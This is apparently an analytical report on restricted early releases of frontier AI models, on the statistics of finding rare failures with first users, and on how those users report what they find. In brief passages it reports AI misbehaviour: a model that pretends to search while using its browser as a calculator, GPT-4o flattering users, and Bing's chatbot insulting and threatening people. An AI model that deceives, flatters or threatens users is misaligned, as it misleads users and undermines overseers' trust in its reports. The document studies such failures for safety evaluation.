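| GPT-5.6 preview, June | OpenAI, with the government informed or approving | "Trusted partners", all based in the US | About 20 | — | — | The partners' names and why OpenAI picked them |
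| Mythos 5.2, November | Anthropic | Vetted security teams and life scientists, who can apply | — | Security and life-science research | From $8 / $40 | How many applicants get in |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | OpenAI | Selected Daybreak Red customers, then all approved ones | A small group at first | Authorised security work, including exploit development | — | Why some approved customers came first |
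| Gemini 4 Argon, September | — | — | — | — | — | — |

Anthropic built Project Glasswing to give defenders time. The verification programmes and Daybreak Red are mainly meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, while letting defenders and scientists work. OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 preview because the government asked for it, and the government said its interest was in security.

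None of these releases was designed mainly to learn about the model, except possibly Gemini 4 Argon, whose purpose is unconfirmed. Their users may still find an unknown hazard by chance, since a security team can notice an agent ignoring an instruction as well as anyone. But neither developer picked its users to represent later customers. Despite its faults, Anthropic's trial of Claude for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers came closer to doing that.

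### Disputes over who is left out

Critics of these programmes often accept that some people should get access first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, finds tiered access reasonable for the most capable models but objects that developers and governments set the tiers without published criteria or a way to appeal. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish its framework.

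Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a partial defence, arguing that the science of judging AI safety is still so immature that the government has little to hide. On this view, the framework mainly gives officials an early look at what is coming, and they would want to keep some of what they learn private.

That is a good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. It gives little reason to hide the rule for choosing partners, since announcing that regional water companies may apply would reveal nothing about the tests to an attacker. The case for withholding partners' names is stronger, because the names could help attackers choose their targets.

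Secrecy harms small companies in two ways. Stan reports that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions, so they may not know whether the framework will cover a model they are building. Small companies that want to use a restricted model may also find that larger competitors get it first. JPMorganChase, for instance, was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners.

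The usual defense of admitting large firms first is that they protect the most people. This justifies admitting Microsoft before a small software company, but not helping one bank before another of the same size. A developer could reduce this unfairness by admitting several competitors together or by working through a body that serves the whole industry.

OpenAI complained that the government's process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and many of the people who defend computer systems. But the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, supported giving some users access first. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, welcomed a phased approach that puts critical infrastructure first, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

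Phasing works well for software that many people share. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a small town's computers can receive the repair even if nobody there has access to the model. But the town gets no such help with a billing program that a local contractor wrote. Anthropic offers a scanning product based on its public models, and will give trusted security teams some of the tools it developed for Glasswing. The executive order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures help, but a scanner built on a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one would find.

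**Allied countries.** The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which only certain American organisations could use. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

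An American official explained that the developers are American companies and that the government wanted to secure US systems first. That priority is understandable for a government, but it means the developer gets less testing. The British institute regularly examines models before release and may notice what American testers miss. The developer also gains little experience with other countries' software and laws from a preview that excludes foreign organisations.

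In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) suggest that allies negotiate guarantees of access, noting that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without warning or contractual remedy. They also caution that most successful break-ins still result from basic security failings, so the danger to these countries is more in the future than the present.

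RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly sets out when the AI Office may demand information or evaluate a model. The EU example shows that a government can examine models under published rules. It is less helpful for choosing customers, because the powers RUSI describes are for evaluation.

No university appears among Glasswing's named launch partners. Academic researchers have other routes to advanced models, but those awarded access do not always end up using it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten access programmes, most of them for models that were not under a restricted preview. Nine gave eligibility criteria, but six did not specify how long access would last. In eight or nine, depending on who coded the terms, it was unclear whether a researcher could begin the intended work without further action by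 the university.

Lavinda had won 25 places for a scientific team at an American university whose rules required a review even of free AI tools. She requested a review and received an automated ticket, but no decision within 18 days. This is a single case, and the coders often disagreed about the path from award to use, but it is still a useful warning to a developer planning a short preview. If her team had been among the partners for GPT-5.6, the 12-day preview would have ended before anyone on the team could log in.

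**Government approval.** In an article for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, Adam Conner argues that the government has created a licensing system without authority from Congress. He gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly grants early access to the Republican National Committee and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute similarly warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that officials could use the selection of partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

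The evidence supports Conner's claim that OpenAI was under pressure. The White House can answer that the order is voluntary and rules out licensing, but a company that has just seen a rival lose its newest models will find a government request hard to refuse. The evidence does not show that officials have rejected a particular customer for political reasons.

There are also good reasons to involve the government. Officials know about threats and weaknesses that no developer can see, and developers have commercial reasons to prefer certain customers. OpenAI itself says that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure and court review. A published rule for choosing first users, with written reasons for each refusal, would meet much of his concern and still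 let the developer use what the government knows.

### Aspen Digital's five questions

Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, propose handling early access the way security researchers handle newly discovered flaws. Researchers once published flaws without warning, and companies sometimes denied they existed. Both sides gradually accepted common rules that protect researchers who act in good faith and give companies time to fix the flaws. The Comcast employees want similar public rules for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and list five questions the rules should answer.

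The table applies the questions to Project Glasswing and the GPT-5.6 preview, using what Anthropic and OpenAI made public when they announced them.

| Question | Project Glasswing | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Partly answered: organisations behind critical software, but with no cut-off or application process | Not answered beyond "trusted partners" |
| What must participants do? | Partly answered: use the model defensively and meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not list | Not answered |
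| How does access grow? | Mostly answered: about 50 organisations, then about 150 more, then further infrastructure providers, maintainers and testers, though without dates | Partly answered: a broad release within weeks, without conditions |
| Who coordinates? | Anthropic, in discussion with industry and the government | OpenAI and the government, with an unclear division of power |
| Who sets and enforces the rules? | Anthropic, without published penalties for misuse | Not answered |

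Project Glasswing does better on every question, though it fully passes none. It does best on growth, because an organisation outside the first group could at least see which kinds of organisation Anthropic intended to admit next. Enforcement is its weakest area, because the announcements do not describe what happens to a participant that uses the model for an attack.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone and regarded the preview as temporary. But written rules help most in emergencies. If OpenAI and the government had already agreed on who qualified, OpenAI could have explained how it chose its 20 customers without naming them.

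Comcast, which employs the authors, also has an interest in the answers, because it runs communications networks and the first question favours organisations whose disruption would harm the country. A software maintainer working alone might put more weight on skill and less on size, though Comcast's interest does not make the question wrong.

The questions cover how to share a defensive tool fairly and safely, but not whether the first users resemble later customers. A developer that wants to find hazards in ordinary work would also have to publish which kinds of work its first users will do and which kinds nobody has tried.

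## How many first users are needed, and for how long

How many users a developer should admit, and how long it should watch them, depend on how rare a hazard it hopes to find. If failures occur at random, only the number of uses matters. But some hazards appear only in certain workplaces, only after months, or only when a great many people use the system, and extra uses do little to reveal those.

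### The rule of three

Suppose a failure has the same small chance p of occurring in every use, and no use affects another. The chance of getting through one use without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n uses is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure has probability p on each use, the chance of not seeing it in n uses is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05. That takes about 3/p uses, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 uses to find with 95% probability. A developer that stopped after 10,000 uses would have a 37% chance of having missed it.

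| How often the failure occurs | Uses for a 50% chance of seeing it | Uses for 95% | Uses for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 690,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The same formula shows which failure rates a trial without failures can rule out. If nothing has gone wrong in n uses, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, n uses would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. Researchers can choose another level of confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out. The 3 becomes about 1.6 at 80% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

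A system that has worked 100,000 times without a failure may still fail three times in every 100,000 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. Shorter records leave room for much higher failure rates. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises giving an AI agent more freedom after ten approved actions, because ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

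*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests. A widely used set of 520 harmful requests is large enough to find a failure that occurs once in 100 attempts, but far too small for rarer ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts is 77% as likely to pass all 520 as one that fails half as often, so a clean result hardly helps tell the two apart.

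### Counting organisations as well as uses

A hazard often depends on something about the workplace, such as an old accounting program or an unusual way of naming files. Suppose it can arise in only 5% of workplaces. If 20 partners are chosen at random, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them has such a workplace, and then no amount of use will reveal the hazard. With 50 partners the chance is 8%, and the developer needs 59 for a 95% chance of including at least one such workplace. The GPT-5.6 preview had about 20 customers and Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, so either could have missed such a hazard even if its members had been a random sample of workplaces.

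The next table shows how much the spread of users across workplaces matters. The hazard occurs once in 500 uses at 5% of workplaces and never at the others, or once in 10,000 uses overall. In every row, the first users run the system 30,000 times in total.

| Organisations | Uses by each | Chance that all miss the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,000 | 77% |
| 20 | 1,500 | 38% |
| 100 | 300 | 10% |
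| 1,000 | 30 | 5% |

Going from 20 partners to 100 reduces the chance of missing a hazard by almost three quarters without any additional use. But each new partner needs an agreement, a security check and someone to read its reports. A developer that can't manage 100 partners will gain more from adding a few very different workplaces than from asking existing partners to use the system more.

Partners with the same software and habits count as fewer than their actual number, like the two banks in the earlier scoring example. Even ten freelancers count as little more than one workplace if they copy their instructions to the model from the same website.

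A developer can sometimes accept less than 95% assurance of detecting a hazard. In the earlier two-period example, a pilot was better than immediate full release if its detection probability exceeded about 0.66. For a hazard found in 5% of workplaces, 22 partners would be enough to exceed that threshold, provided that every affected partner encountered and reported the hazard.

### When a clean record proves less than it seems

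The formulas count only failures that reach the developer. If users recognise and report only a share s of failures, the number of uses needed rises from 3/p to 3/(ps). The share was 45% at the bank in the scoring example, so a 1-in-10,000 failure would take about 67,000 uses to find instead of 30,000. This assumes that users have an independent chance of noticing the failure each time it occurs. If the same staff would overlook it every time, only other users can reveal it.

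Some failures please the people they affect. Users may give high ratings to a model that flatters them, as GPT-4o did after an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical studies, recommends that before being reassured by a study that found no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long.

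Supervision during the trial causes a similar problem. When a person checks every action and rejects the bad ones, a clean record partly reflects the reviewer's work. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes this point about agents that earn more freedom through approved actions. The operator needs to know how often the system will fail without a reviewer, but the trial only shows how often it fails with one. The developer can estimate the unsupervised rate better by recording every action the system proposed and whether the reviewer approved it.

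An agent's attempts may also build on one another. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start an agent at each stage ten times, and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no stage is easier in real use than in the test. A trial in which agents start afresh each morning therefore gives little reassurance about a product that keeps its files and notes for months.

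### Harm that needs time or a crowd

More users cannot fully replace a longer trial. Suppose 1% of an assistant's users eventually make a serious mistake because they rely on it, on average six months after they start, with the same risk each month. A developer that followed 300 people long enough for all such mistakes to happen would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Only about 15% of the mistakes would happen in the first month, so a one-month trial would need almost 2,000 people for the same chance. If the mistake becomes possible only in the third month, once people have stopped checking the assistant's work, a one-month trial will miss it however many people take part.

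The relevant period is how long each person has used the system. Someone who joins in the last week of an eight-week trial adds only one week of experience, so the trial's length can overstate how long people have used the system if many of them joined near the end.

Other harms appear only when many people use the system. For example, two companies might each use an agent to negotiate prices, and trouble might arise only when the agents deal with each other. If the first users are a random 1% of the eventual users, they form only one in 10,000 of the eventual pairs. A developer can create more such encounters by giving the system to nearly everyone in one group, such as all the firms in a small trade. This conflicts with spreading users across many kinds of workplace, so it calls for a separate trial. Even then, the developer won't see effects that depend on a whole country's use, such as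 millions of people receiving the same bad advice on the same day.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by extrapolating from the test questions most likely to produce the forbidden behaviour. They call this likelihood a question's elicitation probability.

The researchers use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Then they fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the number of questions, and extend it to the number of questions expected after release.

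In an invented example, the riskiest question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third as the number of questions grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the riskiest question in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2% and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, so a developer could anticipate failures without having seen any.

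Jones and colleagues' forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. They underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average question. But the typical error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong.

The method is sensitive to which ten questions happen to rank highest in the sample. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that questions after release would resemble those before. They suggest collecting the sample from past usage or a small beta test. First users would then also supply realistic questions, but the forecast would still be unreliable if attackers changed their approach after release.

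For most of their misuse forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword. Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They sampled from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrected for the alteration. This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. They also found that harmless rewording of a question could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, which is another reason to choose first users who phrase things differently from one another.

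Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also made failures more common and then inferred the original rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs and a lightweight preliminary scan, they estimated rates as low as one in 100,000 in versions of a small model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

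These methods can greatly reduce the number of uses needed to study a known failure, but they don't find new kinds.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers used real conversations with an old model to predict how often a new one would misbehave. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the predicted rates with those in real use after release.

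OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between models, the researchers correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13.

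The results for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. Overall, the researchers' predictions were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the real system, which better engineering may reduce.

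Replaying conversations can also reveal unexpected behaviour. An automated search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they checked.

The study also shows why three expected occurrences are too few for unknown hazards. The researchers assumed that their search would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, each had to occur about 20 times on average. With a sample of some 700,000, they could therefore rule out only behaviours more common than 0.00286%, or about 2,900 cases a day at 100 million daily uses. The rule of three would have given a limit almost seven times lower.

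Their data also suggest that a trial should last more than a week. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this.

Replay is cheaper and safer than a pilot for hazards that occur in ordinary conversations, but OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The main study excluded business, API and coding customers. It covered only the next reply, so it could not show what users did with a bad answer.

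In a separate experiment on agents, the researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff and had a model imitate the tools. When the model had access to the original session, the old code and past tool responses, a judging model could hardly distinguish the imitation from real work. But old records contain no examples of a tool that nobody has used yet. A developer that has replayed its old conversations can therefore choose first users mainly for their new tools and new kinds of work.

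### What carries over from drug trials

Drug companies also start small, typically testing a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred patients, and then on up to a few thousand. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a reaction that affects fewer than one in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Kaur's lesson from disasters such as thalidomide, which followed approvals based on small trials, is that researchers kept running trials but learned to limit each claim to what the trial's size could support.

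AI developers can also use a comparison group. The rule of three works for a distinctive failure, such as a deleted database, that people can trace to the system, but many harms look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose 1% of invoices contain an error without an assistant, and using one raises that to 1.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test, the developer would need about 163,000 invoices prepared with the assistant and as many without it. A distinctive failure that affected 0.1% of invoices would probably appear within the first 3,000 prepared with the assistant.

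*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that when Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, introduced an AI adviser, it gave the adviser to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The rest served as a comparison group. The system ran silently for them, which showed when it would have given advice. Staff also watched clinicians at work and found that slow computers were delaying the advice, a problem earlier testing had missed.

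Silent running can also be useful before a pilot. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes it as the second of four phases, after component tests and before supervised use. Silent running limits harm because nobody acts on the output, but for the same reason it can't reveal overreliance. The paper does not treat a successful silent phase as enough to justify live use.

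Drug trials also share some weaknesses with AI pilots. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain that volunteers may differ from other patients, for example by being more careful about their health. They also warn that a trial can underestimate liver damage if doctors diagnose it inconsistently. To avoid the same problem, a developer should give all its partners the same written definition of a failure before comparing their reports.

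The biggest difference is that a drug stays the same during a trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let medical AI change during a trial, with continuous monitoring of each change. This is more realistic than freezing a model for months, but it weakens the statistical evidence. If a developer updates its model after 20,000 clean uses and then observes 10,000 more, those 10,000 alone rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. Adding the earlier uses is reasonable only for failures that the update could not have affected.

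People also change how they use a system, and some try to make it fail. A patient's body may adapt to a pill, but patients don't keep finding new uses for it and sharing them with friends, as AI users do. AI trials have the advantage of speed, since a few thousand people can produce a million uses in a month, but a month of use can't show the effects of six months of habit.

### Setting the size and length of a trial

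A developer can work out how many first users it needs, and for how long, by starting from the worst harm it is willing to miss. Suppose it expects people to use an office assistant 10 million times a day after release, and it wants to catch any fault that would send confidential files to the wrong person more than 100 times a day.

1. **Convert the harm into a rate.** A hundred cases in 10 million uses is one in 100,000.
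2. **Choose an acceptable chance of missing it.** At 5%, the developer needs 3 × 100,000, or 300,000 uses. If it needs several sightings to recognise an unfamiliar fault, it should replace the 3 with a larger number, up to about 20.
3. **Allow for failures that go unreported.** If half of them reach the developer, it needs 600,000 uses.
4. **Set the number of organisations.** Suppose the fault arises in 5% of workplaces, and half of those would never notice or report it. The developer then needs 119 organisations, because only one in 40 would reveal the fault.
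5. **Find the slowest harm.** If each organisation has 50 users who make 20 requests a day, the group will reach 600,000 uses in about five working days. But if staff take eight weeks to stop checking the assistant's work, the trial should run for at least eight weeks after the last organisation starts.
6. **Decide what an update will do to the count.** Start again for any failure that the update could have made more likely.
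7. **Estimate the harm from the trial itself.** Over eight weeks, the group would make nearly 4.8 million uses and send about 48 files to the wrong person if nobody stopped the trial.

The expected number of failures may rule out a trial. A trial with a 95% chance of showing a failure will produce about three on average, if the failure is as common as the developer fears. Three misdirected files may be acceptable, since someone can ask the recipients to delete them, but three failures that could each kill someone are not. The developer has to look for that kind of failure with tests, simulations and silent running.

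The developer can also count warning signs instead of completed harm. For example, it could have a person approve every outgoing file, and record each time the assistant tries to send one to the wrong address. If the assistant makes ten such attempts for every one that an unsupervised user would let through, the developer needs only a tenth as many uses. Kaur recommends the same approach for tests, counting borderline answers when failures are too rare to measure.

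A developer that can recruit only 20 partners should say what such a trial can establish. With 20 randomly chosen workplaces and perfect reporting, it would have a 95% chance of detecting a hazard only if the hazard arises in at least 14% of workplaces. With 50 workplaces, that threshold would fall to 6%. If the developer chose partners for their security or importance instead, these percentages would apply only to workplaces like theirs.

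## Getting findings from first users and passing them on

A first user who notices a failure has to tell the developer, who then has to decide whether to warn other users, regulators, rival developers or the public. Findings get lost at both steps. A lawyer may stop a report before it leaves the user's office, or the developer may read it and tell nobody.

### How a finding reaches the developer

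Developers have four main ways of learning what happened in a trial.

| Channel | What it reveals well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and automated monitoring | Each step the system took, including failures that no user noticed | What happened afterwards, and failures the monitor was not built to recognise |
| Incident form | Failures a user recognised and thought serious | Small oddities, and mistakes the user finds embarrassing |
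| Interviews | Changes of habit, such as staff no longer checking results | Rare failures that people have forgotten |
| Forum shared by first users | Patterns that each user takes for an isolated accident | Anything a user would hide from a competitor |

Suppose an AI office assistant puts an old price in a letter to a customer. The log records the letter but not that the price was wrong. Three weeks later the customer complains, and a clerk corrects the price without thinking of the assistant. She never opens the form for reporting faults, so an interviewer who asks her what she last had to correct has a better chance of finding this one.

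Users also need to know where to send a report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has a form for security flaws in the company's systems and a separate email address for safety problems and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its rules. Unlike a security researcher, a payroll manager whose assistant has just sent a file to the wrong person may not know which to use, so a trial should have one named contact who sorts the reports.

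### What privacy terms hide

Many organisations will try a system only if the developer promises not to keep their data, but that promise prevents the developer from checking their past use for faults found later. If a customer reports in the fifth week that the assistant has been putting outdated bank details on invoices, a developer with 30 days of records can search them for the same fault at every other customer. Without those records, it can only ask customers to search their own files. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for its Mythos models allows such a search, but the company's temporary exception for some security customers does not.

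Customers may also object to having their work used to train new models. Security firms have a strong reason to, because one session can contain an unrepaired flaw in a client's network. OpenAI's Daybreak programme serves such firms. Besides the Red tier, it has a Blue tier, which removes guardrails that block some legitimate defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it told customers they could keep opting out of having their Daybreak use included in model training, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), citing CyberScoop. OpenAI also added monitoring for rule-breaking and made the model check in with the company more often during high-risk work.

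Sessions in which a model oversteps its instructions would help OpenAI train a better-behaved one, but penetration testers who share a client's weaknesses may be breaking a contract and helping to build a product that competes with their own firms. Customers can opt out of having their sessions used for training, but they should still expect monitoring. They need to ask who reads a flagged session and how long OpenAI keeps it.

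### The complaint about Bing's chatbot

In November 2022, a user reported on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney, a chatbot the company was testing in its search engine Bing, had insulted them and claimed that nobody would believe a complaint about it. Microsoft introduced a new Bing chatbot, built on a more advanced OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023. Within days, people were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions because it had found that long sessions could confuse the model.

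The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the forum post that month and asked what Microsoft had known before the launch. The company told The Verge that it had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020 and had used what it learned in the new Bing. The older chatbot used earlier models, so the complaint did not prove that the new one would behave the same way. But it described behavior that Microsoft could easily test for by holding a long, hostile conversation with the new version.

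The complaint had reached a forum that Microsoft owned, but it is less clear whether it reached anyone who could delay the launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that a safety board shared by the two companies had learned of tests in India from reports of strange behaviour, and had not stopped the wider release. A developer can avoid this by sending serious reports directly to the people who decide on the next stage and keeping a record of their answers.

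### Why first users keep quiet

A written report can become evidence in court. If a hospital tells a developer in March that the developer's assistant misreads dosages, and the assistant harms a patient in April, the patient's lawyers will ask why the hospital was still using it. A hospital may also fear bad publicity, even if it caught the error before it harmed anyone.

Developers usually need the original request and files to reproduce a failure. A manufacturer's might include its prices, its suppliers and a design it hasn't announced. The manufacturer can remove these secrets before sharing them, but that takes time and may also remove the details that caused the failure.

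First users may also fear losing access. A partner that reports misuse by one of its own employees gives the developer a reason to close its account, and one that complains often may expect to be left out of the next preview. This fear is reasonable when a developer chooses its partners without published rules, as in most of the restricted releases of 2026.

### Waiting for someone else to find out

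Other organisations have nothing to hide because they have never tried the system. They are waiting for someone else to take the risk.

Suppose two firms are considering the same AI system. The system is equally likely to be safe, in which case each firm that adopts it gains 10, or harmful, in which case each loses 14. Adopting it without more information is worth −2 on average, so neither firm would do so. A pilot costs 6 and reveals whether the system is safe. Knowing this is worth 5 to each firm, because it can then adopt the system only if it is safe.

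If one firm runs the pilot and both see the result, each gains 5, but the firm that runs it pays 6 and so loses 1. Neither volunteers, even though their combined gain of 10 exceeds the cost. If the pilot cost only 3, either firm would run it rather than do without the information, but each would still prefer the other to go first.

Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. In a paper of that name, Bolton and Harris (1999) studied people who learn from one another's trials. They found that free riding makes each person experiment less, but an encouragement effect makes them experiment somewhat more, because a good result today persuades others to run trials that the first person can learn from.

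Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, calculated when people give up. In their model, a firm can use a familiar method with a steady return s, or a new one that is either worthless or produces occasional successes worth g on average. The longer the new method goes without a success, the less likely it is to work. N firms acting together would keep trying until the chance that it works has fallen to

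μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs),

where μ is the rate at which firms discount the future divided by the rate at which a working method produces successes. If s is 1, g is 2 and μ is 1, a single firm gives up at a chance of one in three, while two cooperating firms continue until it falls to one in four. When two firms decide separately, and both follow the same strategy, they also stop at one in three. The second firm's existence makes the information twice as valuable but doesn't make the search last any longer. There is no encouragement effect here, because a single success settles the question for everyone.

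These models are about hopes of success, while first users of an AI system are also looking for danger. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) is a closer match because it deals with a technology that may fail too often. But all three papers assume that everyone sees the result of every trial. A real firm can run a pilot and keep the result to itself, so a developer has to persuade it both to try the system and to report what it finds.

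### Paying for reports

Suppose reporting costs the firm in the example another 2, in lawyers' fees, staff time and embarrassment. The table compares some ways of persuading a single firm to go first.

| Arrangement | Gain to the firm from a pilot | Does the other firm learn the result? |
|---|---|---|
| No help | −1 | No, because there is no pilot |
| Credit of 2 towards the cost | 1 if it keeps quiet, −1 if it reports | No, because the firm keeps quiet |
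| Credit of 2 and a duty to report | −1 | No, because there is no pilot |
| Credit of 4 and a duty to report | 1 | Yes |
| Credit of 2, a duty to report, and legal protection that cuts the cost of reporting to 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Credits by themselves pay for use of the system, as Anthropic's did in Project Glasswing. A developer that wants to hear about failures could release part of the credit only after the user gives an interview or completes a report, whether or not the user found a fault. Paying for each fault would encourage users to report trivial ones.

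A contractual duty is weak unless the developer can tell when a user breaks it, so it works best for events that leave a trace, such as a deleted database. It also discourages cautious candidates (see the third row), who are often the best at recognising failures.

Legal protection makes honesty less risky for users. The developer can promise not to end a trial because a user reported its own mistake, and not to pass the user's name to anyone unless the law requires it. But only a legislature could stop an injured customer from suing the user. Broad immunity would be unfair to bystanders, who would lose their right to compensation so that the developer could learn more.

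American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports this way within ten days. Pilots trust NASA partly because it doesn't regulate them or sell aircraft. AI developers could give a similar role to a university or an industry body.

Reports are harder to keep anonymous in a small preview. If only one of 20 partners is a hospital, an anonymous report about patient records identifies it. Pooling reports from several developers' trials would hide the source better, although the engineers could no longer call the user to ask what happened. Whoever runs the pool could pass their questions to the user without revealing the user's identity.

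A developer can also reduce free riding by inviting one firm at a time, since a firm that declines can't be sure its rival will accept. Keller, Rady and Cripps found that players do better when they share the burden of experimenting more equally, so competing firms could take turns going first with successive versions.

### Who asked for Glasswing's confidentiality terms

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it expected partners to share information with one another "to the extent they're able". It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any repaired flaws it could disclose. But the partners' agreements contained confidentiality clauses that soon became controversial.

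Accounts differ on where the confidentiality clauses came from. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement preventing them from telling other organisations about critical flaws. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson's reply that there had never been a specific Glasswing agreement of that kind. Anthropic said partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them.

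Both accounts can be true. A clause that one partner requested for its own protection could still stop another from warning a supplier.

Gottheimer asked Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreements. He wrote in his letter that a large hospital or utility, for example, should be free to warn smaller organisations about a flaw it finds in software they also use. He also urged OpenAI to let participants in its security programme share such findings. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes a wider worry that information about threats was staying within a small group of large companies. Financial regulators had been making the same complaint privately, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

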